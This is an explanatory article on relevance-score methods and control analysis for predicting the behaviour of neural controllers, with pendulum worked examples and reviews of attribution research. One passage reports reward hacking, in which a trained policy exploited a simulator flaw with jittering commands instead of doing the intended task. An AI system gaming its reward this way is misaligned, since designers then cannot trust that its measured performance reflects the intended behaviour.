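# Saliency methods and control theory as ways to predict the behaviour of neural controllers

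## A neural network inside a feedback loop

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Engineers use it to produce controllers for robots, motors and aircraft. These controllers output a continuous quantity, such as a torque, many times a second. Such a controller has thousands or millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them what the machine will do. Two families of tools are meant to help. Relevance scores, from machine-learning research on explanation, trace an action back to the inputs behind it. Control analysis, from engineering, studies the controller together with the machine. They miss different problems, and it is an open question which of them better predicts each kind of failure.

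### Policy, plant and return

Reinforcement learning and control theory developed separately and often use different words for the same thing. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) compares the two vocabularies. The trained network that maps sensor readings to an action is called a *policy* in reinforcement learning and a controller in control theory. Below, "policy" and "neural controller" mean the same thing. The machine or process that the policy acts on is the *plant*. Its *state* is the list of numbers that describes it completely at one moment, such as the angle and angular velocity of a swinging rod. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning, distinguishes the state from an *observation*, which may leave out some of those numbers. An action is *continuous* if it can take any value in a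 range, as a torque can. A move in the board game Go is not continuous because it is chosen from a finite list.

A rule for how the state changes completes the picture. Control engineers usually write it as

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)) + η(t),

where s is the state, a the action, f the physics of the plant, and η whatever disturbs it from outside, such as a gust of wind. Reinforcement learning researchers prefer to treat the next state as a random draw whose odds depend on the current state and action. The difference is mostly one of habit.

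A control problem can be as small as the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, a standard simulated practice task. The policy receives three numbers (the cosine and sine of the rod's angle, and its angular velocity) and returns one, a torque between −2 and 2 newton-metres. OpenAI's sample policy network, with two hidden layers of 64 units each, would have 4,481 adjustable parameters for this task.

After every step the simulator computes a reward,

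r = −(θ² + 0.1·ω² + 0.001·u²),

with θ the angle from upright, ω the angular velocity and u the torque. The reward is zero only when the rod stands upright and motionless with the motor idle, and at worst it is about −16.3. One run of the simulation is an *episode*. Here it starts from a random angle and stops after 200 steps. The *return* is the total reward collected in an episode, so on this task it lies somewhere between about −3,255 and 0. Many algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor that shrinks with time.

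Training increases the average return. In actor-critic algorithms, which Vernade and colleagues take as their standard case, the policy is the "actor", and a second function, the "critic", estimates how much return to expect after a given action in a given state. The algorithm runs episodes, uses the rewards received to correct the critic's estimates, adjusts the actor's parameters to favour actions with high estimated returns, and repeats. This can take millions of simulated steps, but falls in simulation don't damage any hardware.

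The return is an average, though, so it can hide instability that occurs only under some conditions. *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (2022) gives cases in which a policy that no small adjustment could improve still destabilises the plant for some values of its physical parameters. Training can still produce such a policy if gains at other values outweigh the loss. A tester who looks only at returns will probably miss the instability if it affects a small fraction of the values. Control engineers, by contrast, have traditionally put stability before optimal performance, which Vernade and colleagues call "often a luxury".

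### From one action to a whole trajectory

A machine that plays back a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what happens runs in *open loop*. When the policy takes in new observations, it forms a *closed loop* with the plant. Each action changes the state, and the changed state is the policy's next input. Åström and Murray (2006) warn in *Feedback Systems* that simple causal reasoning becomes circular here, because each part influences the other, so the system has to be analysed as a whole. Their early engineering example is the governor of a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, two spinning balls move apart and close the throttle, which slows the engine until the balls come back together. A well-designed governor holds a nearly constant speed as the load changes, but badly applied feedback can cause oscillation or runaway behaviour in an otherwise stable machine.

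The accuracy of single actions is not enough to predict how a controlled system will behave, because the feedback loop can shrink or enlarge earlier deviations. Suppose that a policy is slightly wrong at every step, and that each mistake pushes the state 0.01 further from where it should be. If the loop also shrinks the existing deviation by a tenth per step, the deviation levels off at 0.1. If the loop instead enlarges it by a tenth per step, the deviation reaches about 11.6 after fifty steps. The policy's mistakes are the same size in both cases, so checking only the error in each action would not distinguish the two loops.

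Real learning problems can show the same gap. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied policies that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions, without practising on the plant. They assumed smooth physics, a smooth expert, and a plant in which disturbances die out quickly, both on its own and under the expert's control. They proved that, even under these favourable conditions, there are problems where every smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in operation than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof uses two possible plants that are both consistent with the recordings. An imitator that copies the expert closely enough to score well will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a plant, sending random torques or none at all gave larger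 errors at first, but the plant damped them out, and both methods ended with smaller errors than every learned policy in the comparison.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, distinguish the error in the imitator's actions along the expert's own trajectories from the distance between the trajectories that imitator and expert produce. Stability connects the two, which in their sense means that the effect of a disturbance is bounded and fades with time. They also found that if the plant is stable by itself, the policy can keep the trajectories closer by committing to several actions in a row and ignoring the state in between. A slightly wrong policy then has fewer occasions to react to its own mistakes.

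These theorems concern imitation and do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where the policy runs in the loop during training, so its errors affect the states it is trained on. However, this training covers only the simulator and the states visited there. On a real machine with a heavier load or a slower motor, the policy may compute the same action from the same observation, but the errors may add up differently.

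### Unsafe and unintended behaviour

Behaviour is *unsafe* when the closed loop enters a state that a written requirement forbids. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) defines safety formally using a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. The system is safe if no trajectory that begins in the first set ever enters the second. For a balanced pendulum, the requirement might be that the rod never leans more than 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. If a light push sends it to 0.6, the loop is unsafe, however good its average return. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys logical languages for writing such requirements, with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", so that a computer can check a trajectory against them.

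*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that, because motors have limits, there may be permitted states from which every available action eventually leads to a violation. For example, suppose a one-kilogram weight on a one-metre rod is at rest, leaning 0.3 radians from upright, and must not pass 0.5 radians. Gravity pulls it further over with a torque of about 2.9 newton-metres. If the motor can supply only 2 newton-metres, no policy can keep the weight within the limit.

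Behaviour is *unintended* when the policy does something its designers did not want, whether or not a written requirement forbids it. *The Open Ant* (2026), a paper about a legged robot for reinforcement learning research, describes an example. Training in simulation produced a policy that earned high rewards by switching its commands back and forth between extremes, which made the robot's feet jitter rapidly. The motion exploited an inaccuracy in the simulator, and the physical robot could not reproduce it. The designers wanted a policy that would work on the robot, so the behaviour was unintended even if it broke no safety rule. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term *reward hacking* for exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of doing the intended task.

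A fall is usually both unsafe and unintended, but behaviour can be one without the other. The robot's jittering is unintended, but it could stay within every written limit. A policy can also do what its designers intended at every step and still take the plant into a forbidden state, because the motor responds late or the load has changed. Whether behaviour is unsafe can be decided from the trajectories and the forbidden set, but deciding whether it is unintended requires knowing what people wanted, which is not in the plant's equations.

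### What each kind of tool takes in and returns

A saliency method takes the policy and one observation, and scores how much each input contributed to the action. Some methods also take a reference observation for comparison. Control analysis takes the policy and a model of the plant, and describes the system's trajectories: whether small deviations shrink, how much delay the loop tolerates, or which starting states end in failure.

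*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action. Basic relevance scores explain a single action, although some researchers use them to build summaries of a whole policy. The scores do not take the plant as an input, so if an engineer moves a policy to a heavier machine, every observation gets the same scores as before, even if the new loop oscillates and the old one did not. Control analysis accounts for the change, but it requires a model of the plant, and its conclusions are only as reliable as that model.

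### A pendulum near upright

One small system will serve to try out both kinds of tool. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, derives the equation of a pendulum with a motor at its pivot, measuring the angle from the hanging position, where gravity pulls the rod back. If one measures from the upright position instead, the gravity term changes sign, and Poonawala, in *The Simple Pendulum*, writes it that way. Leaving out friction, the equation is

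m·l²·θ'' = m·g·l·sin θ + u,

where m is the mass of the weight, l the length of the rod, g the acceleration due to gravity and u the motor's torque. The symbol θ'' stands for the angular acceleration, the rate at which the angular velocity ω changes. Now take a weight of one kilogram on a weightless rod of one metre, and divide through by m·l². Near upright, sin θ is almost equal to θ (the error is under 0.2 per cent at 0.1 radians and about 4 per cent at 0.5), which leaves

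θ'' = 9.8θ + b·u, with b = 1.

The number 9.8 is g/l, which determines how strongly gravity turns a leaning rod. The factor b is 1/(m·l²), the angular acceleration that one newton-metre of torque produces. A heavier weight would make b smaller but would not change the 9.8.

With the motor off, only θ'' = 9.8θ remains. Gravity accelerates the rod in the direction it leans, and more strongly the further it leans. The rod would stay upright forever if θ and ω were both exactly 0, but no real rod meets that condition. A rod released at rest 0.01 radians (about half a degree) from upright leans about 0.11 radians after one second and more than 0.5 radians after a second and a half.

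Suppose that training has produced a policy which, near upright, behaves as

u = −(15θ + 1·ω).

This formula describes the network only at small angles. At larger angles the network may compute something quite different, and often it must, because a motor too weak to lift the rod directly has to swing it back and forth to build up energy first, as Tedrake explains. Near upright, the term 15θ pushes against the lean, and the term 1·ω pushes against the motion, much as friction would. At θ = 0.1 with the rod at rest, the torque is −1.5. Gravity contributes an acceleration of 0.98, so the total is −0.52 and the rod starts back towards upright.

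If the rod leans by the same 0.1 radians but is already returning at 1.5 radians per second, the two terms are 1.5 and −1.5. They cancel, so the motor applies no torque, although either term alone would have moved the rod.

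## What a relevance score says about a continuous action

Researchers developed most relevance scores for classifiers, networks that sort their inputs into categories. For example, *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, traces the label "rooster" back to the pixels showing the bird's head and comb. A positive score there marks evidence for the label, and a negative score evidence against it. A controller's output is a physical quantity, so the sign of a score gives the direction of the input's contribution to that quantity. For the pendulum policy u = −(15θ + 1·ω), a score of −1.5 for the angle means that the angle accounts for 1.5 newton-metres of torque in the negative direction.

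In the formulas below, F is the function that the policy computes, x is the current observation, and x_i is one of its inputs.

### Gradient, and gradient times input

The *input gradient* is the partial derivative ∂F/∂x_i. It measures how much the action would change per unit change in input i if the other inputs stayed the same. Many papers use its absolute value and call that *saliency*. For the pendulum, the gradients are −15 newton-metres per radian for the angle and −1 newton-metre per radian per second for the velocity, in every state where the linear formula holds. These numbers depend on the units. An engineer who measures the angle in degrees but leaves the velocity in radians per second gets −0.26 newton-metres per degree for the angle, which makes the velocity look more important even though the policy is the same.

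*Gradient times input* defines the relevance of input x_i as x_i · ∂F/∂x_i. At θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.2, the torque is −1.7. The angle contributes −15 × 0.1 = −1.5 and the velocity contributes −1 × 0.2 = −0.2, or 88 and 12 per cent of the relevance respectively. The contributions add up to the action, and switching from radians to degrees does not change them.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the gradient a *local* attribution because it describes the response to tiny changes around the current input. They call gradient times input *global* because it describes an input's effect compared with a baseline, here zero. Samek and colleagues prefer gradient times input for explaining a single decision of a linear model. A linear model's gradient is the same for every observation, so it cannot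 explain why the torque is −1.7 now and was +0.4 a moment ago.

A weakness of the product is that it depends on the position of zero, which is often a convention. At θ = 0 the angle gets no relevance, although the gradient is still −15. If the sensor measured the angle from the hanging position, the same lean would be 3.24 radians and its contribution would be −48.6. A constant of +47.1 inside the network would offset the change.

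### Passing relevance back through the layers

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts at the output and works backwards. The output unit receives a relevance equal to the action itself. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

R_j = Σ_k [ a_j·w_jk / (Σ_l a_l·w_lk + b_k) ] · R_k

Here a_j is the output of unit j, w_jk is the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer, b_k is a constant that unit k adds (its *bias*), and R_k is the relevance that unit k has already received.

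A small network can show the steps. A *ReLU* unit outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Take four of them:

- h1 = ReLU(10θ + 2ω)
- h2 = ReLU(5θ − ω)
- h3 = ReLU(−10θ − 2ω)
- h4 = ReLU(−5θ + ω)

This two-layer network outputs u = −h1 − h2 + h3 + h4, which is exactly −(15θ + ω). At θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.2, h1 is 1.4, h2 is 0.3, and h3 and h4 are 0, so u = −1.7.

The backward pass begins with that −1.7. Unit h1 contributed −1.4 of it and h2 contributed −0.3, so they receive those amounts. Inside h1, the angle supplied 1.0 of the 1.4 and the velocity 0.4, so −1.0 goes to the angle and −0.4 to the velocity. Inside h2, the angle supplied 0.5 and the velocity −0.2, for a sum of 0.3, so −0.5 goes to the angle and +0.2 to the velocity. The totals are −1.5 for the angle and −0.2 for the velocity, the same as with gradient times input.

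Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree when all the nonlinear units are ReLUs. For other units, LRP replaces the slope f′(z) used by the gradient with f(z)/z, the ratio of the unit's output to its input. With tanh, a common S-shaped function that passes through zero, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. With the sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 at z = 0, the ratio grows without limit as z approaches zero, and the scores became meaningless in Ancona and colleagues' experiments.

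Division also causes trouble in control because a controller near its target computes actions close to zero much of the time. In h2 the angle's share was 0.5/0.3, or 167 per cent, because the two contributions partly cancelled. When they cancel almost completely, the shares become very large, so the common ε variant adds a small number to the denominator, which absorbs some of the relevance. At θ = 0.1 and ω = −1.5, the pendulum's two terms cancel and the torque is zero. The ε variant then has no relevance to distribute and gives both inputs zero, whereas gradient times input gives −1.5 and +1.5.

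Other variants, such as LRP-γ, favour positive contributions over negative ones. This may suit a classifier, where positive contributions are evidence for a label, but there is no reason to favour one direction of a motor's torque.

### Scores relative to a baseline

Some methods make the comparison explicit by asking the user for a baseline observation x′. *Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the current observation and averages the gradient on the way:

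IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice a program evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*. For a linear policy the gradient is the same along the whole line, so each score is the gradient times the input's difference from the baseline. The pendulum's scores are again −1.5 and −0.2 when the baseline is the upright, motionless rod.

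Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline where the output is near zero. The upright rod at rest meets that condition, but so does the state θ = 0.1, ω = −1.5. Relative to this second state, the angle is unchanged and the velocity is 1.7 higher, so the velocity receives all −1.7 of the relevance and the angle receives none. Both answers are correct because they explain the torque relative to different baselines, one with the rod upright and at rest and the other with the rod already swinging back.

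SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations) uses a formula from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payoff fairly among players. The players here are the inputs. Let v(C) be the average action when only the inputs in the set C keep their current values, and the program draws the rest from a collection of background observations. Then

φ_i = Σ_C [ |C|!·(n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

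where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over all sets C that leave out input i. In words, the program reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how much the average action changes when input i appears, and averages that change over every possible order. For a linear policy with the background values drawn independently, φ_i is the gradient times the distance of x_i from its background average. If the background averages to upright and motionless, the pendulum's scores are −1.5 and −0.2 once more.

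Drawing inputs independently can create observations that no machine could produce. The Farama Foundation's pendulum task gives the policy the cosine and sine of the rod's angle. Combining the cosine from an upright rod with the sine from a horizontal one can give 1 for both, which is impossible for any single angle. Remman and Lekkas (2021) faced this problem in *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, an early application of Shapley values to a physical robot arm. Their policy computed four actions from 20 inputs, including the arm's joint angles and the distance from its gripper to the lever, which depends on those angles. Only some of the scores matched their intuition, and they questioned whether assuming independence had made the scores less accurate.

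### When the motor reaches its limit

The methods give different results once the policy is no longer linear. Suppose the motor can supply at most 2 newton-metres, so the policy's last step clips the torque to between −2 and 2. At θ = 0.25 with the rod at rest, the formula gives −3.75 and the motor delivers −2. A slightly larger or smaller angle would also give −2, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero. Both scores imply that the angle has no influence, although the motor is running only because the rod is leaning.

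Sundararajan and colleagues argued against plain gradients with a similar case, a network with one input whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the output differs from its value at the baseline. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because it averages the gradient along a path from the baseline, and that path includes the slope. For the pendulum, the gradient is −15 over the first 53 per cent of the path from upright to 0.25 radians and zero after that. The average is −8, so the angle gets a score of −8 × 0.25 = −2, which equals the whole torque.

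The table compares the angle's score in the two states, with upright and motionless as the baseline and as SHAP's only background observation.

| Method | Question about the torque | θ = 0.1, ω = 0.2 | θ = 0.25, ω = 0, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | How would it change if the angle changed slightly? | −15 per radian | 0 |
| Gradient times input | How much comes from the angle, judging by the slope here? | −1.5 | 0 |
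| LRP | How much flowed from the angle through the network's units? | −1.5 | 0 or −2 |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the difference from the baseline built up through the angle? | −1.5 | −2 |
| SHAP | How much does revealing the angle change it on average? | −1.5 | −2 |

LRP has two entries because its result depends on how the network implements the clipping. If a single unit clips the torque, the ratio of its output to its input is 2/3.75, and LRP assigns the angle a relevance of −2. A network can also do the same clipping with ReLU units, as −2 + ReLU(z + 2) − ReLU(z − 2), where z is the unclipped torque. At z = −3.75 both ReLU units output zero, so the −2 comes from the constant and LRP assigns the angle zero relevance. Sundararajan and colleagues consider such differences a defect because the two networks compute the same action for every observation.

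A zero gradient is still useful information about a feedback controller, because it means the motor has stopped responding to the angle. At 0.25 radians, gravity exerts about 2.4 newton-metres, so the rod falls even though the motor is pushing as hard as it can. At 0.15 radians the gradient is also zero, but gravity exerts only about 1.5 newton-metres and the motor can still overcome it. Neither the zero nor the baseline methods' −2 distinguishes these cases, because the difference is in gravity's torque, which is part of the plant.

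Integrated gradients and SHAP can also disagree with each other. At θ = 0.2 and ω = 2, the unclipped torque is −5, of which −3 comes from the angle and −2 from the velocity. Integrated gradients divides the clipped torque of −2 in the same proportion, giving −1.2 to the angle and −0.8 to the velocity. SHAP gives −1 to each, since either input alone would bring the motor to its limit. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement and call a preference for one result "somewhat subjective".

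Researchers tried to settle the choice of saliency method by proving that only integrated gradients meets a list of reasonable requirements, called axioms. Others later found counterexamples to this claim. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the argument with four different sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. Shapley values are also the only method that satisfies their own set of axioms. Because different axioms lead to different methods, an engineer still has to decide which axioms fit the question about the motor.

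### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

All of these scores explain an action, but an engineer may care more about its consequences. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three things to explain: *behaviour*, which is how the policy acts; *outcomes*, which are the consequences, measured by the expected return; and *predictions*, which are estimates of that return, such as those of a critic. The framework, SVERL, computes Shapley values for all three, using a different v(C) for each.

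They illustrate the difference with a car that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right, but the road to the left is just as short. The sign influences the car's behaviour but not the outcome, because the return is 8 either way. At the second junction a wrong turn ends the episode. The correct turn gives a return of 9 and a random turn gives 4 on average, so the sign influences both the behaviour and the outcome.

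Predictions can differ from both. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player facing a perfect opponent always draws. The predicted return is zero in every position, so every square gets a prediction score of zero. But when the player must block a line, the opponent's two marks have the highest outcome scores, because a player who could not see them might lose.

This distinction led to a criticism of earlier research, in which several teams had applied SHAP to a policy or to a *value function*, which estimates the return from each state. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) tested SHAP on a value function for a small grid where the best move is always north. In one square, the vertical coordinate received a score of −0.5, although the player would have earned a return of 8 from there with or without knowing that coordinate. They concluded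 that SHAP on a value function explains predictions, that SHAP on a policy explains behaviour, and that none of the earlier work explained outcomes. The 2025 paper extends this conclusion.

The criticism is fair when someone reads the angle's 88 per cent as its importance for keeping the rod up. It does not invalidate SHAP for continuous policies, and Beechey and colleagues treat this use of SHAP as a special case of their own behaviour score.

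For continuous actions, SVERL assumes that the policy draws its action from a bell curve of fixed width, and it explains the mean, μ(s). When only the inputs in C are available,

v(C) = E[ μ(S) | S_C = s_C ],

which is the average of μ over the states that the running policy visits and that share those input values. This avoids impossible observations. The paper mentions a pendulum's torque as something to explain in this way but gives no worked example, because one would need an estimate of how often the policy visits each part of a continuous state space.

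Suppose that ω equals 2θ in every state the pendulum visits, and that the average of these states is upright. Each input can then be calculated from the other. At θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.2, the average torque is therefore −1.7 if one or both inputs are available and 0 if neither is, so each receives −0.85. This is a 50–50 split, whereas SHAP with independent inputs gave 88–12. With this choice of v(C), the scores of a linear policy no longer reduce to its gradients, and an input that the network ignores can receive credit because it is correlated with one that the network uses. The scores also depend to some extent on the plant, because a heavier weight changes which states the pendulum visits.

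The outcome score depends directly on the plant because the return does. Under its definition, the policy lacks inputs only in the state being explained and has all of them in every other state. A pendulum almost never returns to exactly the same angle and velocity, so in effect the policy would lack the input for a single step. A stable loop corrects one wrong torque, so the angle's outcome score would be small, even though the rod would fall if the policy lost the angle permanently. Beechey and colleagues leave the continuous version of outcome scores to future work.

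### Computing the values

Exact Shapley values soon require too much computation, because the number of input sets doubles with every added input and each v(C) is an average over all states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which replaces the calculation with two trained networks. The first estimates v(C) by taking a state with some inputs blanked out and predicting what the policy would do with all of them. Because the missing values are not in its input, the best it can learn to predict is the average, which is v(C) by definition. The second network learns to output a score for every input, so that the scores in each set C add up as nearly as possible to v(C) − v(∅).

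On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 53 states, few enough to compute the scores exactly, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Errors in the first network carried over into the second. A variant replaces the first network with the policy's output in one randomly drawn state that matches the available inputs. It halved the training time and was as accurate as training on exact values of v(C). Larger versions of the game, with up to 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, all needed about the same number of training updates. Training converged on these versions, but its accuracy is unknown because nobody can compute the exact scores at that size.

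All these experiments used discrete actions, but the authors expect the method to adapt easily to continuous ones. Continuous states are harder, because the averages need many visits to similar states and a record of past runs contains few.

### SHAP on an industrial controller

Engineers use the simpler kind of SHAP. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to run a tool factory's compressed-air supply, which has three 30-kilowatt compressors and about five cubic metres of storage. The policy receives the pressure, a forecast of demand over the next few seconds and the compressors' current levels, and sets the compressors' output. They trained it in a simulator fitted to two weeks of factory measurements. On one representative day of recorded demand, it kept the pressure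 under the 8-bar limit and used about 4 per cent less energy than the factory's existing controller.

The team computed SHAP values for 120 randomly sampled states, against a background of 1,024 others, and averaged absolute gradients over 800 states. Pressure ranked first by both measures in every set-up, usually followed by the first forecast value. The rankings differed in a set-up with three compressors and three forecast values, where one compressor's level ranked above the first forecast value by SHAP but not by gradient.

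Bar charts of average absolute scores do not show the direction of an effect. Signed averages would not help, because Beechey and colleagues prove that behaviour scores average to zero over the states that a policy visits. Bezold and colleagues recover the direction by plotting each SHAP value against the input's own value. As a plant engineer would want, low pressure and a high forecast raised the compressors' output, and high pressure lowered it. The effect of pressure was nearly linear.

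The compressor levels' low scores are weak evidence that these inputs hardly matter. The team computed relevance scores for the sum of the policy's outputs, so an input that shifts work from one compressor to another without changing the total would score zero.

They also examined a policy after only five rounds of training. For this policy, one compressor's level was the most relevant input, ahead of pressure. They concluded that such scores are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well. But the scores may have correctly described a bad policy. If so, a strange ranking is a reason to inspect the policy, though only someone who knows compressors would recognise it as strange.

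To relate the scores to behaviour over time, the team computed them along sweeps in which either demand or pressure followed a preset curve while all other inputs stayed fixed. The paper calls these sweeps closed-loop trajectories, but the pressure in them did not respond to the compressors, so they could not show an oscillation between policy and plant. The evidence that the policy respects the 8-bar limit comes from the simulated day of operation. The paper describes the policy as "operationally safe" and also calls for more research on rare and adversarial conditions before anyone fully endorses its use in safety-critical systems.

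## Tests of whether relevance scores predict what a policy does

Relevance scores can sum exactly to the policy's output and still mislead an engineer about what the policy will do next. If the angle accounts for −1.5 of the −1.7 newton-metres of torque on the pendulum, the engineer might reasonably expect that a slightly larger lean will bring a stronger push back, or that the rod will fall if the angle sensor fails. An experiment can refute either prediction.

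Researchers call scores *faithful* if they match what the model does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of scoring methods, notes that researchers measure this in several ways that are not equivalent. One check is whether the scores add up to the change in the output, which integrated gradients and SHAP pass by construction. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the common test in reinforcement learning is to remove the inputs that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the policy's performance drops. That test involves the whole closed loop. A simpler question is whether the scores predict how a single action responds to a change in one input.

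### A limit on integrated gradients and SHAP

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for many methods the answer is no. Their theorem covers every method with two properties, both of which integrated gradients and SHAP have. Write Φ_j for the score of input j, and μ for the baseline, which can be one observation or a whole collection. *Completeness* is the adding-up property of integrated gradients, now with an average over the baseline:

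Σ_j Φ_j(F, μ, x) = F(x) − E[F(X)], with X drawn from μ.

*Linearity* applies when the policy is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, F(x) = Σ_j F_j(x_j). Each input's score must then depend only on its own function:

Φ_j(F, μ, x) = Φ_j(F_j, μ_j, x_j).

Now suppose that an engineer has two rival hypotheses about how the action responds when x_j moves by up to δ. Under one the torque rises with the angle, and under the other it falls. The engineer sees only the scores and applies some rule h, which turns them into a probability of choosing the second hypothesis. Let 𝓕₀ be the set of policies for which the first hypothesis is true and 𝓕₁ the set for which the second is. Two numbers measure the rule:

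Spec = the lowest value of 1 − h(Φ) over all policies in 𝓕₀,

Sens = the lowest value of h(Φ) over all policies in 𝓕₁.

These are the worst-case probabilities of being right when the first or the second hypothesis is true. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, and any rule that ignores the scores altogether gives a sum of exactly 1. The theorem is that, for every possible rule,

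Spec + Sens ≤ 1.

The proof constructs policies that behave differently near x but receive the same score. In the pendulum, for example, the rod might be at rest and leaning 0.1 radians, with upright as the baseline. Policy A computes −15θ everywhere. Policy B's torque goes from 0 at upright to −1.95 at 0.07 radians, then weakens steadily to −1.05 at 0.13 radians. Both policies output −1.5 at 0.1 radians and 0 at upright, so the angle's score is −1.5 in both cases. If the rod leans 0.13 radians instead, policy A applies 1.95 newton-metres against the lean and the rod returns. Policy B applies only 1.05 against gravity's 1.27 or so, so the rod starts to fall.

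Scores can also differ when the behaviour is the same. If a policy computes −15θ around 0.1 radians but outputs −1.5 when the rod is upright, the angle gets a score of zero.

The input gradient distinguishes policies A and B, since it is −15 for one and +15 for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rule based on the gradient can reach 1 on both measures when the question is whether the output is sensitive to very small changes in an input. Integrated gradients and SHAP do no better than guessing on the same question, because their scores also depend on what the policy does at the baseline, far from the input being explained. How small the changes must be depends on where the policy's slope changes. For example, policy B's gradient at 0.1 radians is a poor guide to its behaviour below 0.07 radians.

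### What the theorem assumes

One of the theorem's assumptions is that part of the baseline lies outside the range of inputs in question. This is true if the baseline is upright and the engineer asks about leans between 0.07 and 0.13 radians. It is false if the rod leans 0.01 radians and the engineer asks about leans within 0.02 radians of that, because the range then includes upright. In that case, the score divided by the lean is the average slope between upright and the current angle, which is useful. The theorem may therefore not apply much of the time to a controller that stays close to its target.

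The other assumption is that the candidate policies include every way of joining the local behaviour to simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent all of these combinations, but linear policies cannot. Most scoring methods describe linear policies correctly.

The theorem also describes the worst case over all the policies a network could represent. Training does not sample these policies at random, and a reward for keeping the rod up would probably not produce policy B. Experiments are needed to measure how often the scores are misleading for trained networks.

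Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They varied one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and tested whether the scores predicted the direction of the network's response, or whether it responded much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the images. None of the networks was a controller, but a policy with a handful of physical inputs has more in common with the tabular cases, which is some reason to prefer the gradient for local questions about it.

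*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. SHAP scores for 116 internal features correlated weakly with the size of the effect of altering each feature (0.26) but not with its direction (−0.05). The weights of a linear probe, a simple model fitted to the features, correlated with the direction at 0.41. These weights are the probe's gradient. A controller must get the direction right, because a torque of the right size but the wrong sign pushes the rod over.

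Running the network on many nearby inputs can also answer questions about a single action, without relevance scores. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a model with ten inputs whose output changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to tell whether a 5 per cent change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1 per cent. The test gives no false positives and detects more than 90 per cent of real sensitivities. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but small policy networks take little compute to run.

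### From salience to strategy

People often use relevance scores to support claims about what a policy has learned to do over many steps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing policies from 11 papers. All the claims relied on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect the policy's output. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

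They then tested three such claims on policies trained to play the Atari games Breakout and Amidar. Each claim had the same form: a certain object is salient, so the policy has learned to recognise something, and this explains a certain behaviour. If a claim like this is true, the saliency should follow the object when the experimenter moves it. They ran the tests in Toybox, a version of the games in which an experimenter can set the state directly, for example by moving an enemy, and the game redraws the screen to match. Saliency methods usually alter pixels instead, which can produce images that the game would never show.

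In Breakout, a player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the valuable top rows. Saliency maps highlighted tunnels, and a popular explanation was that the policy aims at them. To test this, Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, including the tunnel. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when they moved it left and strengthened when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original saliency pattern. The saliency therefore depended largely on the tunnel's position on the screen.

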